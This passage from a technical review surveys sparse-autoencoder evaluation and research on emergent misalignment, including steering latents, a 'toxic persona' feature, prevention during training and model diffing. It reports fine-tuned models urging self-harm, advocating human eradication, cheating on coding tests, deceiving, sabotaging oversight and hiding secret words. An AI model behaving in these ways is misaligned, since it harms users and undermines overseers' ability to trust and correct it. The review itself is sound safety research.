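This can't explain the results with equally common features, but geometry can. Suppose an activation consists of one true feature, and three latents at right angles to each other each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. Together they explain

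0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

of the activation, though each of them is 60 degrees away from the feature. A large random dictionary offers many such partial matches. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation typically has a similarity of about 0.34, which explains 12 percent of it. Repeatedly choosing the best match for whatever is left would, after 20 choices, leave roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8 percent, unexplained. An SAE has to choose its latents in a single pass, so it will do worse than this, but it doesn't need the right dictionary to reach 70 percent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for SAEs whose directions stay close to random, and present it as a hypothesis.

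How well SAEs recover features depends on how tightly the features are packed. Heap and colleagues put 512 features into 256 dimensions, and their SAEs recovered them almost perfectly at suitable settings. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension because people train dictionaries of about that relative size. But researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and nobody knows how many features a real model has. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well with a wrong dictionary, but not how often this happens in language models.

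### Frozen random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues next trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' parameters at or near random values. An SAE's encoder computes how active each latent is, and its decoder contains the dictionary vectors. In the frozen-decoder baseline, the dictionary is random and only the encoder is trained. In the frozen-encoder baseline, each latent responds to a random direction, and only its threshold and dictionary vector can change. In the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, the dictionary vectors can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

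In the headline comparisons, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. These figures make the baselines look more uniformly successful than they were. The table gives detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

| | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
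|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully trained** | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| **Frozen decoder** | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| **Soft-frozen decoder** | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| **Frozen encoder** | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matches full training in every column. Across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL, so it is too strong to say that the baselines match it. Still, a random dictionary scores surprisingly close to a good one. Guessing gives 0.50 in the probing test, so the frozen decoder achieved 87 percent of full training's advantage over guessing.

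The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to any direction at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen dictionary has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to an arbitrary feature, but its vectors can still move much closer to that feature than random directions typically are. Its success on RAVEL is therefore weak evidence that random directions are enough, especially as the fully frozen decoder scored only 0.554.

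A check by Chanin helps interpret the other baselines. Chanin made two damaged versions of a trained SAE. The first had a shuffled dictionary, so every latent was active on the same inputs as before but had another latent's vector. The second had random weights throughout and a threshold chosen to keep L0 the same.

| Score | Intact | Dictionary shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
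| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or interpretability, because neither uses the dictionary vectors. A random decoder can affect these scores only by influencing how the encoder learns. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for them, and it did worse, with 0.638 in single-latent probing and only about 30 percent of its latents above 0.7 on interpretability. All six scores detect an SAE that is random throughout, but readers could easily mistake 0.745 for the score of a mediocre SAE if nobody reported the baseline.

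### Five requirements for a score

Chanin lists five properties of a good score. The score should track the SAE's true quality where that can be measured, rise during training, and change little when the evaluation is rerun with a new random seed. It should also differ between SAEs by more than its own noise, and rank them the same way under settings that should be interchangeable.

To measure noise, Chanin ran every test five times on one SAE. If repeated runs have standard deviation s, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation s√2. Once the uncertainty in estimating s from five runs is included, two SAEs' scores need to differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95 percent level.

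Chanin measured true quality using artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which has 16,384 known features. Some of these features can occur only when a broader feature is present. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these data, paired each SAE's latents with true features and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The last column gives the rank correlation between each score and this average. Some scores have no value because they need real text or a real language model.

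| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | – |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | – |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
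| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | +0.60 |

At its standard setting, TPP can distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differ by more than the average TPP score. SCR looks acceptable when N = 10 latents are ablated, but it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At N = 500, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. Perhaps ablating so many latents also removes information the classifier needs for its real task, though the audit didn't test this.

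Chanin also followed four SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens of training. At N = 50 and above, SCR and TPP declined for all four. Even at N = 10, SCR declined for the two BatchTopK SAEs, so someone who relied on SCR would conclude that training was making those SAEs worse. Chanin recommends dropping both scores.

The RAVEL average varied much less over the five runs than the two scores it combines. The cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score 0.018, but their average had one of only 0.001. If the two scores had varied independently, that figure would have been about 0.013, so when one rose, the other must have fallen by almost the same amount. Two runs with the same RAVEL score can therefore differ in how well the edit works and how much else it disturbs.

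### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers mostly need scores to choose between slightly different designs. To test this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, three times each with different random seeds, and evaluated them repeatedly during training. For each of 34 scores, Chanin then computed

share due to design = V_design / (V_design + V_seed + V_time)

where the V's are the variances between designs, between seeds for the same design, and between evaluations within one training run. A share above 0.20 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

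Only seven of the 34 scores passed: three measures of reconstruction, the fraction of latents that are ever active, RAVEL, and sae-probes with 1 and 5 latents. For single-latent sae-probes, the share of variance was 0.27, so nearly three-quarters came from elsewhere, although some of that may be real improvement during training. With SCR at N = 10, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. With four equal designs, that would happen by chance 38 percent of the time, so it mainly illustrates how poorly the score separates the designs here.

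Reconstruction scores are thus among the best at telling similar SAEs apart, but the synthetic experiments showed that they can be high even when the dictionary is wrong. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable score overall. It has very little noise (with 5 latents, differences as small as 0.008 are reliable), and it rose steadily during training. However, the audit validated only ordinary sparse probing on the artificial data, where probing scores saturated. With 16 latents, almost every SAE exceeded 0.99 accuracy on single features, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

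Another limitation of sae-probes for finding drivers is that it ignores the dictionary vectors, which researchers use to ablate or amplify a latent. Of the six tests in the audit, only RAVEL, SCR and TPP detected the shuffled dictionary. Chanin rejects SCR and TPP, and the suite supports RAVEL only for Gemma-2-2B.

### Whether useful latents have to be true features

Groups of SAE latents could capture something useful even if individual latents don't correspond to true features. Against this defense of SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues argue that people label and manipulate latents one at a time, so group-level meaning wouldn't support the main applications. They add that even with five latents, the best frozen baseline came within 3.0 to 7.9 percent of full training on probing. But five latents is a very small group, so this test can't rule out structure spread over hundreds.

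Existing scores are poor substitutes for measuring an SAE's usefulness directly. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the interpretability of 90 SAEs with how well their latents could steer a model's output. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The association disappeared when they considered only latents chosen for their large effect on the model's predictions. Chanin also cites studies in which plain logistic regression beat classifiers built on SAE latents, and prompting beat steering with them. A latent can still be useful for detecting or steering a behaviour without being a true feature.

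### Proposals for better benchmarks

To improve the scores, Chanin proposes using many more datasets and training the classifiers more carefully, both of which worked in sae-probes. Chanin also proposes using the same latents for every evaluation instead of sampling new ones. Reusing the same 1,000 latents cut the standard deviation of the interpretability score from 0.004 to 0.002, but a fixed list doesn't carry over to an SAE with a different dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues want researchers to report frozen baselines alongside the scores for new designs, and Heap and colleagues want them to report baselines from randomised networks.

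Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their artificial data as a minimum test. They argue that an SAE design has little hope with real models if it fails on data where every activation is a sparse sum of features by construction. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a design will succeed with real models. TopK recovered nearly all the features in the simpler version of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, but when they trained it on Gemma-2-2B, its frozen baselines were about as competitive as those of the other designs.

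## Which internal features drive broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

An SAE that misses most true features may still contain a few latents that drive a particular behaviour change. Researchers have searched for such latents in models with emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar et al., *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

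The insecure code alone doesn't explain the broad misbehaviour. Most of it disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, as Nadaf notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

### What the misalignment score counts

In most studies, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and

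misalignment rate = misaligned answers / all answers

Some studies count only coherent answers when calculating the misalignment rate. If 40 of a model's 100 answers are incoherent and 12 of the other 60 are misaligned, its rate is 20 percent by this method and 12 percent when all answers are counted.

The misalignment rate depends even more on which questions the model is asked. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, but 6 percent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The judge that scores the answers can also distort the rate. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the rate depended mostly on how often it gave one particular score.

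The rate also combines different kinds of harm. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly on the individual behaviours. Adjusting a latent may therefore lower the rate by removing one kind of harm while leaving the others.

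### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a stricter score in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. A grader rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and only 4s and 5s counted as misaligned. They resampled any answer that was garbled, off-topic, absurd or a refusal. By this score, fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on good advice about the same topics did not.

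They then searched for the latents responsible:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the pretrained version of GPT-4o.
2. Run GPT-4o and nine misaligned descendants on 44 questions. For each latent, subtract its average activation in GPT-4o from its average in the descendants, and keep the 1,000 candidates with the largest increases.
3. Steer GPT-4o with each candidate, which means adding a multiple of its dictionary vector d to the activations at every token (h becomes h + αd). Keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
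4. For each of these, find the largest α that leaves at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. Keep the ten latents that most strongly control misalignment under this limit.

The latents are numbered by their rank in step 2. The strongest at steering was #10, and the lowest-ranked on the final list was #573. None of the nine latents whose activation had risen most made the list, so the size of the increase was useful for making a shortlist but not for choosing from it.

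Wang and colleagues call #10 the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it activated most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activated on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that told the model to play an unrestricted character. When one of these role-play prompts was randomly paired with a harmless prompt, the role-play prompt activated the latent more strongly 96 percent of the time. When it was paired with another kind of jailbreak, the figure was 93 percent. Several of the other nine latents activated on sarcasm.

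### A marker of misaligned models

Experiments on these latents can support three different claims:

| Claim | Experiment | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The latent marks misaligned models | Compare its activation before and after fine-tuning | It may be a by-product of the change |
| It can induce misalignment | Raise it in the model before fine-tuning | Training may have taken another route |
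| Removing it prevents misalignment | Hold it down throughout fine-tuning | The model may no longer learn the narrow task either |

The increase in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in Wang and colleagues' main comparison. However, they had chosen the latents using nine of those misaligned models, so this wasn't a test on new models.

Their experiments with mixed data are more informative. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, and misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice examples or 75 percent of the code examples were bad. The activation of #10 had already risen at 5 percent, when the misalignment score was still zero. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0 percent on the main evaluation, but in other tests it was more likely to deceive and to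 sabotage oversight.

The latent was therefore sensitive to changes that the main score missed. But the other tests also revealed the cheating model's problems, without any inspection of its internals. A warning at 5 percent bad data is useful only if harmless datasets seldom trigger it. One encouraging sign is that #10 was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, where some of the "misaligned" answers were borderline incoherent.

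### Inducing and suppressing misalignment

Steering the original GPT-4o towards latent #10 made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The other nine latents also had both effects. Steering towards #10 improved GPT-4o's predictions of the bad-advice datasets and worsened its predictions of nearly all the good-advice ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore directly favours activating this latent.

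In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same topic, to cancel out changes due only to the topic. They read descriptions of the latents that changed most and chose 25 to 39 per model to steer. The last column gives the highest rate across three training topics in their detailed results, although their summary lists lower figures for Llama and Qwen.

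| Model | Latents steered | Latents that induced misalignment | Highest rate, steering | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The Gemma 3 latent responds to attempts to put the model into an "evil" mode. Steering with it produced nearly twice as much misalignment as fine-tuning did, so the experiment goes beyond reproducing the effect of training and shows how much misalignment the latent can cause when steered strongly.

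Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a latent's activation had changed and how well it steered the model. The latents' descriptions were more useful for choosing which ones to steer with. In the three models where they tested this, latents chosen by description induced 2.2 to 4.6 percent misalignment on average, compared with at most 0.2 percent for random latents from the same shortlist. The descriptions helped predict the results of an intervention here, although interpretability scores can be high even for SAEs trained on random networks.

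In a misaligned Gemma 2 model, lowering one latent associated with megalomaniacal declarations brought the misalignment rate close to 1 percent. In Llama, raising a latent that fine-tuning had weakened, one connected with the model's role as an assistant, cut the rate from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. But lowering the latents that most strongly induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to suppress it across the three topics. A latent's ability to induce misalignment is therefore poor evidence that it keeps a fine-tuned model misaligned.

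### One direction or many latents

A much simpler method uses no SAE. Soligo and colleagues (2025) took the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers:

v = average of (h_misaligned − h_aligned)

Wang and colleagues report that adding a direction, v, to an aligned model made it misaligned, and that removing v from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes such a direction from just 50 pairs of answers, but warns that the direction may also encode differences in content or style.

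Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to character traits. But steering along the direction for one trait may repair only part of the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data, which raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate only to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method, even though its score on an honesty test rose well above the original model's.

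Very small weight changes can cause emergent misalignment too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a rank-one LoRA adapter is enough. Like a ROME edit, such an adapter adds a column b times a row aᵀ to a weight matrix, so for any input x the matrix's output changes by

(aᵀx)b

This change is always in direction b, and only its strength varies. Later layers can turn it into many other changes, so a rank-one change could still activate ten or more latents.

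Researchers disagree about whether all misaligned models share one direction. Soligo and colleagues found that directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a case where the direction didn't transfer. In an Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction left 1.3 percent of answers misaligned. Ablating the direction from a version trained on insecure code raised the rate significantly, to 15.28 percent.

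Researchers could use the latents to distinguish between misaligned models in ways that a single overall direction doesn't allow. Steering GPT-4o with #10 made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering it with #31, a sarcasm latent, did increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and also activated #55, another sarcasm latent, more. Soligo and colleagues could also compute directions for specific kinds of misalignment, but a researcher has to think of the categories first.

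The advantage of latents for controlling misalignment is unproven. Wang and colleagues write that SAEs helped them progress faster than simpler approaches, but this is a report of their experience, not a measured comparison. Their SAE also took 136 billion tokens to train.

### Prevention during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to stop fine-tuning from strengthening the latents at all. They selected 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both induce misalignment and reduce it, then added a penalty to the training objective:

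loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, z_now − z_before)²

Here z_before is a latent's activation in the original model on the same text. The penalty applies only when the latent's activation rises above that value. For latents whose activation falls in misaligned models, the subtraction is reversed.

Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice gave a misalignment rate of 40 percent. The rate was 21 percent with λ = 1,000 and 2.8 percent with λ = 100,000, although 12 percent of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Penalising the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment for other training topics. At an intermediate λ, misalignment fell by 93 percent on average across six topics, while performance on the narrow task (giving bad advice) fell by only 4 percent. Penalising random latents didn't reduce misalignment, and penalising latents chosen only by their change in activation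 reduced it partially.

This is the best evidence so far that particular latents drive the change, but they aren't the only ones that can. With more epochs of training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. As the fine-tuned model wrote each token, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations in the penalised layer with the original model's. The misalignment disappeared, so the signal was still passing through that layer. A new search there found other latents that could steer the model, much as blocking the usual route in GPT-2 revealed backup heads. Penalising both sets of latents kept misalignment lower.

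Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their SAE-based method balances safety and task performance better than several others, including one based on persona vectors. The persona-vector method steers the model towards the bad trait during training, so that training shifts the weights less towards it. The two methods differ in more than their use of latents, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the SAE caused the improvement. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, cite a study that cut misalignment roughly tenfold by ablating directions during training, using directions found without an SAE. Steering away from the bad persona during training can increase misalignment. Nadaf reports that it rose from 24 to 51 percent in one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, perhaps because the weights changed to compensate for the steering.

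### A persona that was already there

Nadaf argues that fine-tuning uses a structure the model already has. To find it, Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations should reflect how the model represents the speaker. For each of four topics, the main differences spanned a four-dimensional subspace.

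The persona subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, but subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.801 compared with 0.513). Better evidence for a separate persona structure is that about 82 percent of its shared core lay outside the corresponding core for style.

| Intervention | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
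| Random subspace removed instead | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36 percent of the misalignment. So a structure can be necessary for the behaviour to form but account for much less of it afterwards.

The prevention result has a serious weakness, which Nadaf acknowledges. Success at the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000, so the model did not learn even the narrow habit of giving bad advice. BLOCK-EM's result is less complete but shows more clearly that broad misbehaviour can be separated from the narrow habit. Nadaf also started from an instruction-tuned model, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining or instruction tuning created the subspace.

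### From latents back to training data

Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that might have produced the persona latents. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 latents that could induce misalignment. The top documents often featured villains, domination or sarcasm. The models' training data isn't public, so the ranking identifies similar text rather than the documents the models learned these patterns from.

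Fine-tuning models on the top documents for each latent raised the activation of 21 of the 23 latents, but the higher activation didn't reliably cause misalignment, even when the human-written text was reformatted as answers to questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 percent, with 32 percent of answers incoherent.

Conversations that a language model wrote from the same documents produced more misalignment, reaching 10.4 percent in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0 percent for conversations based on random documents. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or the model-written style, which the experiment doesn't separate.

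### Failed replications

Emergent misalignment appears less reliably than these studies might suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently across random seeds. It appeared late in training, when the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it. Vetter and colleagues, however, found it in all four of their models, using subtly harmful advice and one seed.

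The security-course control doesn't always replicate. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while those trained on the security-course version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time.

It is also uncertain how quickly misaligned models can be repaired. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in a misaligned GPT-4o to 0.1 percent with 35 training steps on secure code, without needing to know anything about its latents. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw similarly quick repairs but traced them largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once they matched the lengths, they could make the models misaligned again. Nadaf points out that the mismatch was in data the team had generated itself, so it doesn't show that earlier studies had the same problem.

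## Feature-level comparison of two models against whole-model comparison

In the persona study, Wang and colleagues ran one SAE on both GPT-4o and the misaligned models fine-tuned from it. An SAE trained on a single model may have no latent for a concept that only the other model uses. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models. Simpler methods use no dictionary and instead compare the two models' answers or average the difference between their activations.

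A comparison of two models can detect a change, describe it, or show which part of the network causes it. A method that does one of these well may be of little use for the others.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text. Each latent has a single activation strength f, computed from both models' activations, but two dictionary vectors, b for the base model and c for its chat-tuned version:

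base activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

chat activations ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction errors in both models plus a sparsity penalty, λ × Σ f(‖b‖ + ‖c‖). If only the chat model uses a concept, b has nothing to reconstruct, and the penalty shrinks it towards zero. The relative size of the two vectors should therefore show which model a latent belongs to:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖))

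This score is 1 if the base vector b is zero, 0 if the chat vector c is zero, and 0.5 if the two have the same length. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count a latent as chat-only if its score is above 0.9, base-only if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent's base vector is less than a fifth as long as its chat vector.

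Lindsey and colleagues called their model comparisons very preliminary and found many features they didn't understand. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later reported that the latents exclusive to one model were especially hard to interpret. These latents tended to be active on many inputs and to respond to several unrelated things.

### Shared concepts that look exclusive

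Minder and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, which affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a latent's activation is 1, and the concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. For each model, training chooses the vector length s that minimises

(true length − s)² + λs

The best value of s is the true length minus λ/2, or zero if that difference is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat vector gets length 0.7 and the base vector gets length 0. The relative norm is then 1 instead of the 0.85 that the true lengths would give, so the latent wrongly counts as chat-only.

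The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. One latent with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ. A pair of latents that are active on the same inputs, one with only a chat vector and the other with only a base vector, has the same penalty, λ + λ = 2λ. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the single latent over the pair, and in a pair, the chat-only latent will look like something that chat-tuning added. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

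Lindsey and colleagues considered a penalty based on √(‖b‖² + ‖c‖²), which would be 1.41λ for the single latent and 2λ for the pair. They used ‖b‖ + ‖c‖ instead, partly because it was better suited to finding features specific to one model.

To check a chat-only latent, Minder and colleagues look for its contribution in the base model's activations. They find the multiple β of fc that best fits those activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide:

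ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Computing the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error distinguishes the two artefacts, because decoupling leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction, while shrinkage leaves it in the error.

A standard crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B had 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them failed the check for whether they were really specific to the chat model. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising the lengths of their vectors, had fewer chat-only latents in total but more that passed. This method doesn't directly push vectors to be shorter, and if it splits a concept into two latents, both count towards the limit when active.

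In a functional test, the BatchTopK latents with the most extreme relative norms also helped close the gap between the base model's predictions and the chat model's. With the original penalty, the relative norm couldn't identify such latents, so the researchers needed ν to find them. This is useful evidence because chat-tuning is much broader than the fine-tuning in most tests of these methods.

### Models with different architectures

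A crosscoder gives each model its own dictionary vectors, so it can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, among others. Its crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model. A latent in Llama's part has no Qwen vector, so training can't turn it into a shared latent. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than two other crosscoders but usually produced more false positives.

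In the real models, it found the latent for American superiority mentioned earlier and one in Qwen that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, it found one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. Suppressing this latent stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up text instead of reciting the original.

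However, most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Across five training runs with different random seeds or reserved shares, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, the American one four times and some narrower political latents only two or three times. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and then checking the candidates with steering. They also had trouble in preliminary comparisons of a base model with its own fine-tune, which is the case that matters most for explaining a behaviour change. Their baselines were other crosscoders, so we can't tell whether someone reading the models' answers would have noticed the same differences.

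### Comparing answers

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested how much one can learn from two models' answers. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and analysed them in two ways. In the simple method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, an algorithm groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers".

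In the SAE-based method, a separate model processes the answers, and an SAE splits that model's activations into latents. The method bases its hypotheses on latents that are active more often on one model's answers. These latents describe the text and are not components of either compared model. The experiment therefore compares two ways of analyzing outputs and provides little evidence about whether looking inside the models helps.

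To test whether the hypotheses generalised, a language-model judge applied them to 500 new prompts without knowing which model each hypothesis was about. Kempf and colleagues computed

frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the hypothesis names the right model / prompts where the behaviour appears

Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting and how abstract it was. The comparison covered a misaligned Qwen model, a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

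| Average score | Simple method | SAE-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | Above 87% | Above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three pairs | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

Kempf and colleagues judge the methods comparable on generalisation and interestingness. The methods differ consistently in how abstract their findings are, but more abstract findings aren't always better. The simple method found that the newer Gemini used more tables, while the SAE-based method found that it used more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the SAE-based method explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation. Tables had in fact risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent of answers, and equations from 5.2 to 11.1 percent.

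Kempf and colleagues reported frequency and accuracy separately because earlier work had combined them in a score equivalent to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The simple method's hypothesis that the misaligned Qwen model gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 percent but a frequency of only 3.4 percent, so its combined score would be 0.034. The hypothesis that the model gives shorter answers would score 0.73, more than 20 times as much. Sorting the hypotheses by this score would therefore rank the change in length far above the harmful advice.

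Neither method discovered the Gemma model's assumption that its users are female. The model makes this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were suitable for revealing it. Even on those, both the original and the fine-tuned model assumed a female user less than 7 percent of the time. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

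### The average activation difference

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did test whether internal access helps, without splitting the activations into latents. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts and, at the middle layer, computed

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

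separately for each of the first five tokens. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. To interpret δ, the researchers inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted. They also added multiples of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments", and a request for a joke produced investment tips.

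An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The baseline agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead. Agents could also be given a budget of further prompts to send to both models. Another language model, given the true purpose, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5.

The 33 test models had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, and six played a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning.

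| Agent | Further prompts | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
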